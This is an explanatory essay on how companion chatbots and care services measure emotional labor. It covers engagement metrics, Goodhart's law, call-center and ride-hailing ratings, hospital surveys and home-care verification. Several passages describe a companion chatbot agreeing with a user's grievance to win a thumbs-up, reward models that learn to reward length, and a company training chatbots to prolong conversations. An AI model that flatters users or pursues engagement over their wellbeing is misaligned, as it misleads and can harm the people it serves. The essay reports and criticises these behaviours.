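# How companion and care AI products measure success when the work is emotional labor

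## What emotional labor is and why it is hard to measure

Companion chatbots, care robots and therapy apps are AI products that offer people comfort, company and support. A companion is any AI product that people use for company, emotional support or a simulated relationship, whether or not its maker sold it for that. For most of history, only people did this kind of work. Sociologists call the paid version emotional labor, which means producing a feeling in someone else, usually by managing the feelings one has or shows. The makers of these products mostly track how long people use them, whether they come back and how they rate the replies. Those numbers are easy to collect, but it is much harder to establish how closely they track users' comfort.

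Denise, an invented user, is 58 and moved to a new town after her divorce. At 9:40 on a Tuesday night, she tells a companion chatbot that her sister has not called back for the second week in a row. The chatbot replies that this must hurt, asks what she had wanted to tell her sister, and brings up the cat Denise mentioned on Sunday. It also agrees that the sister has been thoughtless. They talk until 10:50. Denise feels lighter, gives the last reply a thumbs-up and goes to bed. She opens the app again on Wednesday.

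The company now has a record of 70 minutes, 94 messages, one thumbs-up and one return visit. It could have the same record whether Denise had a good evening or a worse one, in which she goes to bed too late, settles into a grievance that a phone call would have cleared up, and has a little less reason to look for company in the new town. To know which happened, someone would have to know how lonely she is a month later, whether she rang her sister, and how she would have spent the evening without the app.

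### Hochschild's account

In *The Managed Heart* (1983), a book on flight attendants and bill collectors, the sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild defines emotional labor as calling up or suppressing one's own feelings to keep up an appearance that puts other people in "the proper state of mind". The worker does this for a wage. Hochschild calls it emotion work when people do the same thing in private, such as for a friend or at a funeral. The book develops ideas Hochschild introduced in a 1979 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*.

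Both kinds follow feeling rules, the shared notions of what a person ought to feel in a given situation. People mostly notice such a rule when they break it, for instance by feeling relieved at a funeral. They can then use surface acting, such as smiling without changing their mood, or deep acting, in which they try to change the feeling itself so that the expression follows. Deep acting doesn't require an audience. One student told Hochschild that when he heard a close friend had suffered a breakdown, he was less upset than he thought he should be, so he began to picture the friend in the hospital.

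At work, the employer sets the rules. Delta Airlines encouraged its attendants to think of passengers as guests or children, because it is easier to stay warm toward a guest than toward a stranger who is shouting. At the collection agency Hochschild visited, it helped collectors to think of debtors as loafers or cheats, and the boss told his staff to "create alarm". Attendants had to avoid becoming suspicious of passengers, while collectors had to avoid trusting debtors. When airlines sped up the work, many attendants could no longer manage deep acting for a cabin of 300 people. They fell back on surface acting and worried about being "phony". Some stopped even displaying warmth, which they called going "into robot", and the passengers noticed and grew irritated.

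Hochschild also saw that emotional labor is hard to measure. A boy in a nineteenth-century wallpaper factory could tell when his job was done by counting the rolls. A flight attendant has nothing similar to count because "the product is a state of mind", and the best available sign of success is that the customer seems content. Airlines therefore used a consumer ranking, the *Lucas Guide*, when setting their criteria for good performance. Its inspectors sometimes provoked attendants on purpose to see whether they would stay cheerful, and it ranked Delta first of fourteen airlines in 1980.

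In 1982, the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie tried a cruder approach at six Florida stores. Cashiers wore dollar bills pinned to their uniforms, and a customer who did not get a friendly greeting and a sincere thank-you was supposed to get a dollar. The chain could count the dollars it lost, but that count didn't measure whether the cashiers were sincere.

In a preface written in 2011, Hochschild describes restructured American hospitals where emotional labor, such as coaxing a patient to eat or listening to a patient's story, never appeared on the medical chart. Management therefore treated this work as if it had not happened, although nurses kept doing it in a hurry.

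### What carries over to a machine

In Hochschild's account, jobs that call for emotional labor share three features: the worker deals with the public face to face or voice to voice, the worker has to produce an emotional state in another person, and the employer controls the worker's emotional activity through training and supervision. A companion chatbot fits this description fairly well, although its contact with users is mostly through text, which Hochschild had little reason to consider in 1983. The chatbot's developer also has more control than Delta could have over its flight attendants, because one round of retraining changes the manner of every copy at once.

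There is good evidence that chatbots display emotions that match their users'. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) compared the dominant emotion in each user message with that in the chatbot's next reply, and found that the two matched far more often than expected by chance. For every emotion scored, a stronger signal in the user's message went with a stronger one in the reply. The slopes ranged from 0.089 to 0.333, so the replies followed the user's mood, but well short of one for one. A user who writes sadly will probably get a somewhat sad reply, but counting matches doesn't measure whether that reply comforts the user or keeps them sad.

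The worker's side of emotional labor does not apply to chatbots. Surface and deep acting both presuppose someone who feels one thing and has to show another, and who ends up tired or unsure which smiles are really their own. A chatbot's maker has no such person to look after, but it also loses the useful effects of that strain. Hochschild reports that flight attendants responded to the airline speed-up of the 1970s by slowing down, which gave management some information about its demands. One bill collector noticed that every account with a certain diaper company was in dispute and quietly sided with the customers. People in these jobs can see when the boss's metric no longer matches the purpose of the job, and they can resist. A company that trains a chatbot toward a metric cannot count on that resistance.

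The word "labor" can be defended for machines because the task and the customer stay the same when a chatbot replaces a person, and a common name lets us compare the two. Journalists were already using it this way a decade ago. Slate's *Should We Outsource Emotional Labor to Robots?* (2016) treated the waiter's smile and the nurse's pleasantries as tasks that might be handed over. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) is more exact, dividing Hochschild's concept into feeling labor and articulation labor, the work of putting a feeling into words. People who used AI to write to their partners described it as translation, in which the emotion remained theirs and the AI supplied the wording. On this view, a machine can do part of emotional labor, although the same accounts showed the two parts overlapping. The division also fits Denise's case less well, since she is writing to the machine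 itself and nobody at the other end supplies the feeling.

Hochschild's definition of emotional labor requires managing feelings for a wage. A chatbot earns no wage, and nobody has shown that it has feelings to manage. It seems better to keep to this definition and say that an AI companion produces the result of emotional labor, a state of mind in someone else, without performing the labor. The choice of definition makes little difference to measurement, because either way the thing to measure is the user's state of mind.

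The strict usage also has the advantage of keeping the remaining human workers in view. Annotators grade sample replies so that a model can learn which ones people prefer, and moderators read the conversations that filters flag. Some of the work is surface acting for pay, done by text, which is closer still to the work Hochschild originally described. *Report Reveals the Devastating Cost of AI Intimacy* (Muldowney and Bender, 2025) describes the case of Michael Geoffrey Asia, a data labeler in Nairobi who took a job in what colleagues called chat moderation and found that it required him to assume many false identities in romantic exchanges.

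Users also do some of this work, unpaid. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, analyzed 22,374 discussions from the Reddit forum for Character.AI, a service where people talk with characters that other users have built. They found that users act as both performer and director, playing their own role in the scene while shaping the character's. They also review earlier studies in which some users of Replika, another companion app, felt a need to care for the AI in return. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), also a study of Reddit posts, concludes that user and chatbot produce support together, through validation, prompts to reflect and company, and that other forum members then endorse or dispute it. People who post about their companions are unlikely to be typical users, but these findings make message counts harder to interpret.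 Some of Denise's 94 messages may be comfort, and some may be the effort of getting the character to respond as she wants.

### Companion apps, care products and general assistants

Denise could have had her conversation on several different kinds of product. Companion apps sell a relationship. Bhat (2025), in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, notes that Replika charges for subscription tiers that unlock romantic or erotic interaction, while Character.AI draws on people's existing attachments to fictional or public figures. Care products promise to improve the user's condition. Woebot, Bhat's example, took its methods from cognitive behavioral therapy, often reminded users that it was not human, and referred users who mentioned suicide to professionals. Inflection's Pi falls somewhere between the two: its manner is expressive, but its pace is meant to avoid romance.

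The third possibility is general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) observe that people turn to them for emotional support and something close to therapy. The categories overlap. For example, Snapchat's My AI runs on a customized version of ChatGPT, and *The Three Social Dimensions of Chatbot Technology* (2025) counts it among the chatbots that serve emotional needs.

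Use of this kind is no longer marginal. Two-thirds of people who regularly use AI turn to it at least once a month for emotional support or advice on sensitive personal issues, according to data from 70 countries that Pillay (2026) reported in TIME. The figure excludes people who don't use AI regularly and combines advice with support, so it doesn't show how many people have a companion the way Denise does.

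What counts as success depends on the product. A subscription app earns money as long as Denise stays, while a therapy app may have done its job when she stops needing it. With a general assistant, her thumbs-up on an evening's conversation is pooled with ratings from a great many conversations about recipes and spreadsheets.

### The terms of measurement

The relational goal of emotional labor is to help the user feel less lonely, feel understood or cope better. Progress toward it is hard to measure because it depends on what the user feels, changes over weeks and has to be compared with how the user would have felt without the product. Companies and researchers therefore use the following tools.

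| Term | Meaning | In Denise's case |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | A number that is easy to collect and stands in for a goal that is hard to measure | Any figure in the company's record of Tuesday |
| Engagement | How much people use a product, in messages, minutes, sessions or active days | 94 messages, 70 minutes |
| Retention | The share of users who are still using a product a set number of days after they began | Whether she counts among those still active on day 30 |
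| Satisfaction score | A rating that a customer, patient or user gives to a service or a reply, like the stars a passenger gives a driver | The thumbs-up |
| Outcome measure | A measure of how the person is doing, as opposed to a measure of use | A loneliness questionnaire, now and in a month |
| Reward model | A model that learns to predict a score for a reply; developers then use it to choose replies or to train the chatbot | A prediction that agreeing about the sister will earn a thumbs-up |
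| A/B test | A live experiment that gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares their behavior | Half the users get a chatbot that asks more questions |
| Randomized trial | A study that assigns people by chance to a treatment or a comparison condition and compares how they fare | Half of a group of newly divorced people get the app, half do not |

A/B tests and randomized trials both assign people to groups by chance, so the groups are alike except for what the experimenter changed. They usually differ in what they measure and in who is in the comparison group. In a typical A/B test, everyone uses some version of the companion. The test can show that version B keeps people talking longer than version A, but not how much better off people are than they would have been without the companion. Measuring that benefit requires having some people go without it and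 asking both groups how they are. A loneliness questionnaire is also an imperfect measure of the benefit, but it is much closer than a count of minutes.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy can work well until someone uses it as a target. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, and its best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart originally remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it.

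That sentence covers several different mishaps. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four, and the mildest, which they call regressional, needs no bad luck or bad faith. Let G be the good that an evening does a user and M the length of the conversation, both on a common scale with an average of zero. If the two are only loosely related, then

M = G + noise,

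where the noise is everything else that makes a conversation long: slow typing, a free evening, a talkative mood. Whoever picks out the longest conversations picks out high G and high noise together. If G and the noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected benefit of a conversation of length m is

m × V(G) / (V(G) + V(noise)),

where V is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal spreads, an evening that scores 4 on length has an expected benefit of 2. The longest conversations are still the best bets. They are just less good than they look. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, considers this the easiest of the four to beat, since one can apply the discount in advance.

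A measure that works in the ordinary range can fail at the extremes. Suppose that among ordinary users, who talk for between five minutes and an hour, longer conversations really are better. A company that pushes for length will eventually get four-hour conversations, and data from ordinary evenings doesn't show what those are like. Denise may have had a good talk at 70 minutes, but if she is still talking at 2 a.m., she is losing sleep. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal failure and model it as a relation between proxy and goal that changes above some threshold. It is hard to foresee because the proxy works well below that threshold.

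Another possibility is that length never caused the comfort. Denise may stay because she feels understood, and feeling understood may also be what comforts her. Minutes and comfort would then rise together, and a product manager who noticed this might try to add minutes, for instance by having the chatbot end every reply with a question. That would lengthen the conversations without comforting her more. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) makes the general point that when a link is not causal, changing one side may not affect the other. Reward models can lead to the same error. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score length, and selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better. The problem is relevant to companion products because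 at least one company, Chai, has trained its chatbots to prolong conversations.

The fourth way a proxy can fail requires someone with a goal of their own. In the standard example, which may be a legend, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In Denise's case, that someone might be a product team whose bonus depends on return visits. The team sets up a notification for 9:30 every evening to tell her that her companion misses her, and she opens the app on Wednesday because of the notification, not because Tuesday's conversation helped. Manheim and Garrabrant call such cases adversarial. They add that all four failures grow with the effort put into raising the proxy. That effort can be more constant in a companion product than at an airline, because a reward model can score every candidate reply before Denise sees it, whereas Delta's managers could read a guidebook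 once a year and lecture the staff.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, that is, on how often very large gaps turn up. Such gaps are easy to imagine when the proxy is minutes of conversation. If a small number of users stay up talking until four in the morning for reasons unrelated to comfort, the longest conversations in the data will mostly be theirs, and a company that trains its product on conversation length will be favoring those conversations.

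## Satisfaction scores in call centers, ride-hailing and hospitals

Employers were asking customers to grade emotional labor long before chatbots existed. Experience in call centers, ride-hailing companies and hospitals shows what happens to satisfaction scores when jobs or money depend on them.

### Call centers

Most call centers track how long calls last as well as what callers think of them. Average handle time is the sum of talking time, hold time and the paperwork afterward, divided by the number of calls. If an agent spends 300 minutes on 50 calls, the handle time is six minutes. Managers use the figure to decide how many agents to put on a shift. It works well for that but much worse as a target for agents, because they can lower it by hurrying a widow who is closing her husband's account or transferring anyone with a complicated problem, as well as by solving problems faster. Companion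 app companies usually want longer conversations rather than shorter ones, but length doesn't show whether the person got help in either setting.

The customer satisfaction score comes closer. Companies ask customers a question such as "How satisfied were you with this call?", often on a five-point scale, and commonly report the share who picked one of the top two answers.

The Net Promoter Score, which the consultant Fred Reichheld introduced in 2003, rests on a different question: how likely is the customer, from 0 to 10, to recommend the company to a friend or colleague? People who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, and people who answer 0 to 6 are detractors. Those who answer 7 or 8 count only toward the total. The score is

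NPS = percentage of promoters − percentage of detractors,

so it can run from −100 to +100.

Suppose ten callers answer 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 7, 6, 4 and 0. Four are promoters and three are detractors, so the score is 40 − 30 = +10. Now suppose the agent offers the survey only to the six callers who sounded pleased, and they answer 10, 10, 9, 9, 8 and 7. Two-thirds are promoters and none are detractors, so the score rises to +67 even though the calls were the same.

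Even when everyone answers, the cutoffs mean that an agent can raise the score more by pleading with a nearly happy customer than by helping a furious one. If the agent spends an extra half hour with the caller who gave a 0 and brings that answer up to a 6, the score stays at +10. If the agent instead persuades the caller who was going to say 8 to say 9, the score rises to +20.

Workers plead for top marks when anything less counts as failure. Real Life's *Ambient Cruelty* quotes a restaurant server on the reviews diners leave through Ziosk, a tablet on the table: "The company only counts fives as good scores."

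### What drivers do for five stars

Ride-hailing companies went further than most call centers, because a low score could end a driver's work. Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, studied about 1,350 posts and other items from Uber drivers' online forums and interviewed seven drivers. Uber averaged a driver's last 500 rated trips, and drivers needed roughly 4.6 out of 5 to stay on the app, though the cutoff varied by city. If every rider gives either four or five stars, a driver falls below 4.6 once more than 40% choose four, so a driver could lose the work even if every rider thought the ride was good.

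Most riders didn't know that a 4 was a failing grade, so some drivers put up signs in the car explaining it. They also worried about single ratings. Rosenblat and Stark found that some drivers received deactivation notices over low ratings on their last 25 or 50 trips. One star from one rider lowers an average over 25 trips by 0.16, compared with only 0.008 over 500 trips.

*Standing Out from the Crowd* (Raval and Dourish, 2016) describes what drivers did in response. The study interviewed 18 drivers and surveyed 121, recruiting both groups through social media. Drivers handed out water and mints, played the passenger's music, and avoided any topic that might lead to disagreement, including sports. They also put up with rude remarks and racial slurs. When one driver complained that the mints weren't working, a more experienced driver advised him not to overdo it, because "always being cheerful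 looks fake." The drivers were doing what Hochschild calls surface acting, supervised by customers instead of a manager.

Some of what drivers did to protect their ratings was also bad for passengers. Groups asked to fit more people in the back seat than the law allowed, or got in with open beers, and a driver who refused risked a low score. Some drivers avoided the argument by canceling when they saw a large group or a red party cup. The ratings don't record this avoidance of hard cases, because a rider who never gets in doesn't rate the trip. Other drivers ended trips early to lower the fare, which was a nice surprise for passengers but reduced the drivers' own earnings.

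Nearly half of the drivers surveyed in drivers' forums gave the rating system the lowest possible mark, but forum members are probably unhappier than drivers in general, so this is weak evidence about the whole workforce. The design problems don't depend on who answered the survey, though. Riders could not rate Uber separately from the driver, so those annoyed by the app or the route could show it only in the driver's rating. On a taxi-sharing platform, customers whose first driver had canceled tended to give the replacement a lower rating. Drivers also rarely learned the reason for a low rating. One told Raval and Dourish that some riders marked him down for talking too much and others for seeming to ignore them. He wanted the app to ask riders whether they would ride with him again, or else to make them explain any rating below five stars, either of which would have given him more information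 than his average rating did.

### Why ratings drift upward

Customers can also make ratings less reliable by being kind. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied a large online market for freelance work in *Reputation Inflation* (2018). The average public rating there rose from below four stars to about 4.8 over nine years, according to *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018), which tested new rating questions on the same market. Freelancers may have improved, but the private feedback clients could leave, which freelancers did not see, did not rise along with the public ratings.

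Filippas, Horton and Golden attribute the gap to the harm a bad rating does. A mildly disappointed client doesn't want the freelancer to lose future work, so the client rounds up. Once most clients do this, a four looks like a warning, so the next mildly disappointed client has even more reason to give a five, and ratings become less informative.

*Designing Informative Rating Systems* notes that on oDesk, a freelancing platform, private feedback predicted later feedback, both public and private, better than public ratings did. Ratings were also less inflated and distinguished better between freelancers when clients chose among specific descriptions instead of a number of stars. Public ratings on most platforms still stayed inflated, and a new scale seems likely to inflate too once people's livelihoods have depended on it for long enough.

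### The hospital survey

American hospitals have a much better measure, the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicare, runs this survey of recently discharged patients. It began in 2006, and the public has been able to compare hospitals' results since 2008.

The HCAHPS rules block several of the tricks described above. According to CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2024), the hospital or an approved vendor must contact a random sample of adult inpatients between 48 hours and 42 days after they leave, so staff can't choose only the happy ones. Hospitals must survey patients every month and need at least 25 completed surveys over four quarters before CMS publishes their results. CMS also adjusts the scores for patient characteristics that affect answers but are outside the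 hospital's control. Most of the questions ask how often something happened, such as a nurse listening carefully, rather than whether the patient was satisfied.

Since 2012 the scores have also affected what Medicare pays hospitals, through a program called Hospital Value-Based Purchasing. HCAHPS makes up 25% of a hospital's total score in the program. A hospital earns points for improving on its own past results or for doing well against the national median, whichever gives more, plus some extra points that depend on its weakest area. The cutoff problem applies here too, because only the most positive answer counts, according to CMS's *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP* (2024). If a ward improves care enough that a frightened patient answers "usually" instead of "never", the hospital earns nothing for that patient, even though the improvement is large.

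### The dispute over pain

The biggest fight over the payment rule was about three questions on pain. According to Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017*, they asked whether patients had needed medicine for pain, how often their pain was well controlled, and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. Many clinicians thought these questions rewarded prescribing during an opioid epidemic. A hospital doctor interviewed for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals’ role in the opioid epidemic* described the attitude as "Pain should be controlled, doesn't matter what dose."

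In April 2016 the American Hospital Association asked CMS to suspend the survey's pain questions from the payment formula until they were redesigned. AHA (2016) agreed that the survey should keep asking about pain and that the public should see the answers. CMS took the questions out of the formula that November to remove any financial pressure to overprescribe, though it said there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect." The health department had already said there was only a "very limited connection" between the questions and payments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS proposes eliminating pain management from HCAHPS payment score*.

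CMS then replaced the questions with milder ones, which asked how often staff had talked with patients about how much pain they had and how to treat it, according to U.S. Pain Foundation's *Despite opposition, CMS replace pain questions major survey*. In 2018 the agency proposed dropping those too, out of an "abundance of caution," according to *CMS plans to cut pain management* (2018). None of the survey's eleven current measures is about pain.

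Some evidence suggests that doctors could have prescribed less without lowering their satisfaction scores. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* found that patients' ratings of how well the hospital had controlled their pain, on a scale from 1 to 5, did not change when surgeons prescribed fewer opioids. *Low-Value Antibiotic Prescribing and Clinical Factors Influencing Patient Satisfaction* (2017) similarly found that clinicians did not need to prescribe antibiotics to get high scores.

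These results don't show that the payment rule was harmless, however. A doctor who believes that refusing opioids will hurt the hospital's score has a reason to prescribe them, whether or not the belief is true. The studies test whether prescribing raises scores, but the complaint was about what clinicians did under pressure. Nobody seems to have settled whether that pressure changed their prescribing, and CMS acted without an answer. As a result, hospitals stopped hearing systematically from patients about their pain, though many patients in pain had good reason to want to be asked. The AHA's compromise, to keep publishing the answers but stop tying payment to them, looks better to me than either extreme.

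### Fenton's study and the replies to it

A larger worry is that satisfied patients might be getting worse care. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) followed 51,946 American adults who took part in a national survey of medical spending between 2000 and 2007. In their first year, participants reported how often their clinicians listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time, and rated their care overall from 0 to 10. The researchers sorted them into four groups by satisfaction and compared what happened to them afterward, adjusting for age, income, insurance, chronic diseases, self-rated health and earlier use of care, among other things.

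In the second year, the most satisfied group had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission than the least satisfied group. They also spent 8.8% more on health care overall and 9.1% more on prescription drugs. Death records covered 36,428 of the participants for an average of 3.9 years, during which 1,396 died. The most satisfied group had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). The two middle groups showed no clear increase, so risk did not rise steadily with satisfaction.

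Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments they don't need, some of which do harm. The most satisfied patients reported better health, and their extra risk of death rose to 44% when the analysis left out people with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases. Both findings count against an alternative explanation that Fenton and colleagues anticipated, that sick people depend more on their doctors, like them better for it, and die sooner. *Mortality risk and patient experience* (2016) also counts against the simplest version of that explanation, since hospital patients at high risk of dying gave their doctors' communication lower marks.

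The size of the effect is harder to explain. The forum post *I can or can not get no satisfaction* quotes a passage, apparently from Brenda Sirovich's response to the study, which points out that the 26% excess in deaths is far larger than the 12% excess in hospital stays. If extra care were killing people, one would expect the difference in care to be at least as large as the difference in deaths.

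Much of the same team returned to the question with more data in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), which covered 92,952 adults, of whom 907 died within the two years of the survey. They found no link between satisfaction and death when they adjusted only for age, sex, income and similar factors. When they also adjusted for self-reported health, the odds of death were 57% higher in the most satisfied group than in the least satisfied. After further adjustment for illness and use of care, the link held only among women.

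That pattern could arise without any harmful treatment. Some people may rate everything generously, including their own health. A generous rater who reports "good" health could then be sicker than a harsh rater who reports the same, so comparing the two would make satisfaction look dangerous. This is a guess, and the count of chronic diseases should have captured some of the difference in health. Jerant and colleagues suggest that the pattern reflects characteristics of the more satisfied women rather than the care they received.

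Other research links better patient experience to better care. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* summarizes a review of 55 studies by Doyle and colleagues, in which 77% of the results linked better patient experience to safer or more effective care and 22% showed no link. *Association of patient experience and the quality of hospital care* linked better scores to fewer readmissions and infections. This evidence is also observational, because researchers can't randomly assign patients to be satisfied. A well-run ward may produce both good care and satisfied patients. *Towards a Quality Care Climate Perspective*, a systematic review, supports that possibility. In 32 of 47 studies, patients reported better experiences where the working climate was better, and 30 of 37 studies found better patient outcomes there.

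The two bodies of research conflict less than they seem to. Fenton and colleagues compared individual patients, and much of a patient's rating depends on the patient. Jerant and colleagues note that in most studies of primary care visits, patients' characteristics explain more of the score than clinicians' do. Hospital comparisons average many patients' ratings, so generous and harsh raters partly cancel out. The survey questions also differ. Manary, Boulding and colleagues (2013) defend properly designed surveys in *The Patient Experience and Health Outcomes*. According to *Examining Health Outcomes Compared to Patient Experiences*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, they want questions about a specific visit and the whole care team, asked soon after the event. Fenton's participants, by contrast, looked back over a year of appointments. A hospital's average on a good survey can therefore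 be informative even if we learn very little from one patient's rating of one doctor.

### Software that scores every call

Call centers can now grade emotional labor without asking the customer. Supervisors used to listen to a small sample of each agent's calls, but software can transcribe every call and check whether the agent acknowledged the caller's frustration, apologized or interrupted. Some products also analyze the pitch and pace of the voice. Agents can't choose which calls count, as they can when they pick which customers to survey.

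Language models are fairly good at recognizing empathic wording. In *When Large Language Models Are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), Kumar and colleagues had experts, crowdworkers and models assess 200 text conversations in which one person offered support for another's personal problem. The models nearly matched the experts' level of agreement with one another and were more reliable than the crowdworkers. Experts disagreed more on some qualities than on others, however, and a precise machine score is misleading for a quality that trained people can't agree on. The study also covered only written conversations about personal problems, so its findings may not apply to an angry phone call about a bill.

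Even a perfect score of this kind would measure only what the agent displayed. An agent who learns that the software gives higher scores for "I understand how frustrating this must be" can say it on every call, even to a caller who has heard it twice and wants a refund. Winn-Dixie's cashiers faced a cruder form of the same demand, but at least a customer judged whether the greeting was friendly.

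Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as the voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as excluding software that analyzes only written text, so employers can still score call transcripts for empathy, although agents can fake empathy more easily in their words than in their voices.

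### What the recipient can judge

Some things only the recipient can report. HCAHPS includes questions about how often nurses treated patients with courtesy and respect, listened carefully and explained things in a way they could understand, according to CMS's *Crosswalk of Updated HCAHPS Survey Questions to Person and Community Engagement Domain*. Patients can answer those questions better than anyone could from a chart or recording. In April 2026, Medicare's survey of home health care added a question about how often patients felt that staff "cared about you as a person," according to Medallia's *Home Health CAHPS Survey Changes*. That question comes close to measuring the relational goal itself, provided that the people who answer are a fair sample and that no nurse is asking them for top marks as they respond.

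Patients are less able to judge whether a treatment worked or whether another would have worked better. They may also give a doctor a low score for doing the job well. Fenton and colleagues point out that doctors have to raise subjects such as substance abuse, or the risks of a test the patient has requested, and suggest that weaker satisfaction incentives might make this honesty easier. Other measures can partly make up for what satisfaction scores miss. A call center can check whether customers call again about the same problem, and a hospital can compare its survey results with its readmissions and infections.

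Companion apps have the same gap, and they often collect the rating within seconds of the reply. Denise gave a thumbs-up to a conversation in which the chatbot agreed that her sister had been thoughtless. Developers can use votes like this to train a chatbot. Denise might have rated the conversation lower if the chatbot had asked whether her sister was having a hard month too, even if that question had led her to call her sister.

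## Care of older people: timed visits, quality-of-life measures and the ElliQ robot

Public programs that fund older people's care at home pay for time and tasks, and they check that the worker turned up. They seldom rely on the client's rating. Some researchers have instead tried to measure how much care improves a client's life, which one would also want to know about Denise. Their method is useful for judging ElliQ, a robot that New York State gives to lonely older residents.

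### Paying for care by the minute

Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes, covers personal care at home, such as help with washing, dressing and eating. A care plan typically lists the tasks a client needs and the time they should take, and agencies commonly bill in units of 15 minutes. English councils buy home care in a similar way, and some have bought visits of only 15 minutes.

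Raymond, an invented client, is 84 and lives alone. An aide comes for 45 minutes every morning, and his care plan allows 20 minutes for a wash, 15 for breakfast and 10 for tidying up. During the wash they talk about his late wife's garden. The aide has known him for three years, so she notices when he leaves half his toast three mornings in a row, and she calls his daughter. The plan has no place to record the conversation, what she noticed or the call. A stranger who washed him in silence and didn't notice the uneaten toast would produce the same record and earn the same pay.

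The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 federal law, required states to adopt electronic visit verification (EVV) for personal care by January 2020 and for home health care by January 2023, according to the UCSF Health Workforce Research Center. The system must record six facts about each visit: the service, the client, the worker, the date, the place, and the start and end times. Workers usually enter them through a phone app. The center's *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers* (2021) traces the requirement to federal inspectors' reports that raised concerns about fraud. Those concerns were a legitimate reason to want a record, because a client whose aide never comes gets no wash, breakfast or conversation, and a log can reveal the missed visit quickly.

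The log can also change the care. *Electronic Visit Verification* (2021) concludes that the apps erode support that older and disabled people rely on and shift unacknowledged work onto them and their aides. Its author, Alexandra Mateescu of the research institute Data & Society, interviewed advocates and twenty workers and clients around the country. Workers may have to check in several times a day. The writer Virginia Eubanks, who followed the introduction of the app in Arkansas, told Marketplace that it was glitchy.

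Location tracking causes a more serious problem. Some apps draw a boundary around the client's home and require the aide to be inside it when clocking in or out. OnLabor, a labor law blog, cites a 2020 survey in which clients reported going out less often because they feared breaking these rules. Some states let clients register other locations in advance. Even then, *Working against the Clock* (Mateescu, 2024) points out that the system builds up a detailed record of clients' lives and habits. If Raymond's aide used to meet him at the barber's and now waits for him at home, he is lonelier even though the visit record has fewer irregularities.

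The interviews show how a rule meant only to verify care can restrict it. But they covered only twenty people, too few to show how common such losses are, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk.

One response would be to record more of the work. *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work* (2025) examines how home care workers and their advocates could use data to make overlooked work visible, and warns that the same data could expose sensitive information about workers and clients. That risk is greatest for emotional labor. Logging each conversation in an app would take up some of the aide's 45 minutes and put what Raymond said about his wife into an agency's files.

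### What payroll records showed about nursing homes

In nursing homes, the usual stand-in for attentive care is staff hours per resident, which is sensible because an aide with too many residents can't sit with any of them for long. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, has published star ratings of nursing homes since 2008. The ratings combine inspection results with scores for staffing and quality of care. Advisory Board (2021) notes that the staffing and quality scores depended largely on what the homes reported.

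Nursing homes used to report their staffing on a form at the time of inspection. The form covered only the previous two weeks, so a home that expected inspectors could schedule extra shifts. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required homes to report payroll data instead, and Medicare first used that data in its ratings in April 2018.

Seven in ten homes had lower staffing than they had reported, and average staffing fell by 12%, according to McKnight's, a trade publication. McKnight's also reported a similar finding by researchers at Harvard and Vanderbilt, who studied records from 15,399 homes for April 2017 to March 2018. In that study, 70% of homes had claimed more direct care staff than their payrolls showed, and the discrepancy was largest at for-profit homes.

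The new data soon lowered some homes' star ratings. In July 2018, Medicare gave 1,387 of 15,616 homes, about 9%, its lowest staffing rating, KFF Health News' *Neglect Unchecked* reported. Some of these homes had gone at least seven days in a quarter without a registered nurse. Others had sent no payroll data, or had sent figures that Medicare couldn't verify, so not every downgrade proved that a home was understaffed. About half of the 1,387 also lost stars from their overall rating, according to KFF Health News.

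Some of the earlier overstatement was probably careless rather than dishonest. Barbara Bowers, a nursing scholar at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told WPR that it was sometimes deliberate but that homes often just didn't keep track. Either way, the rating was misleading for families choosing a home.

Payroll records are harder to inflate because homes also use them to pay staff, who notice when their hours are wrong. However, the ratings used quarterly averages, so a home could rate well and still have days with too few staff to sit with a resident who needed company. AARP quotes a finding that on the worst-staffed days at an average home, each worker on duty looked after nearly twice as many residents as on the best-staffed days. The health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, found that 7% of homes fell below a federal staffing requirement on at least 30 days in 2018, and another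 7% did so on 16 to 29 days.

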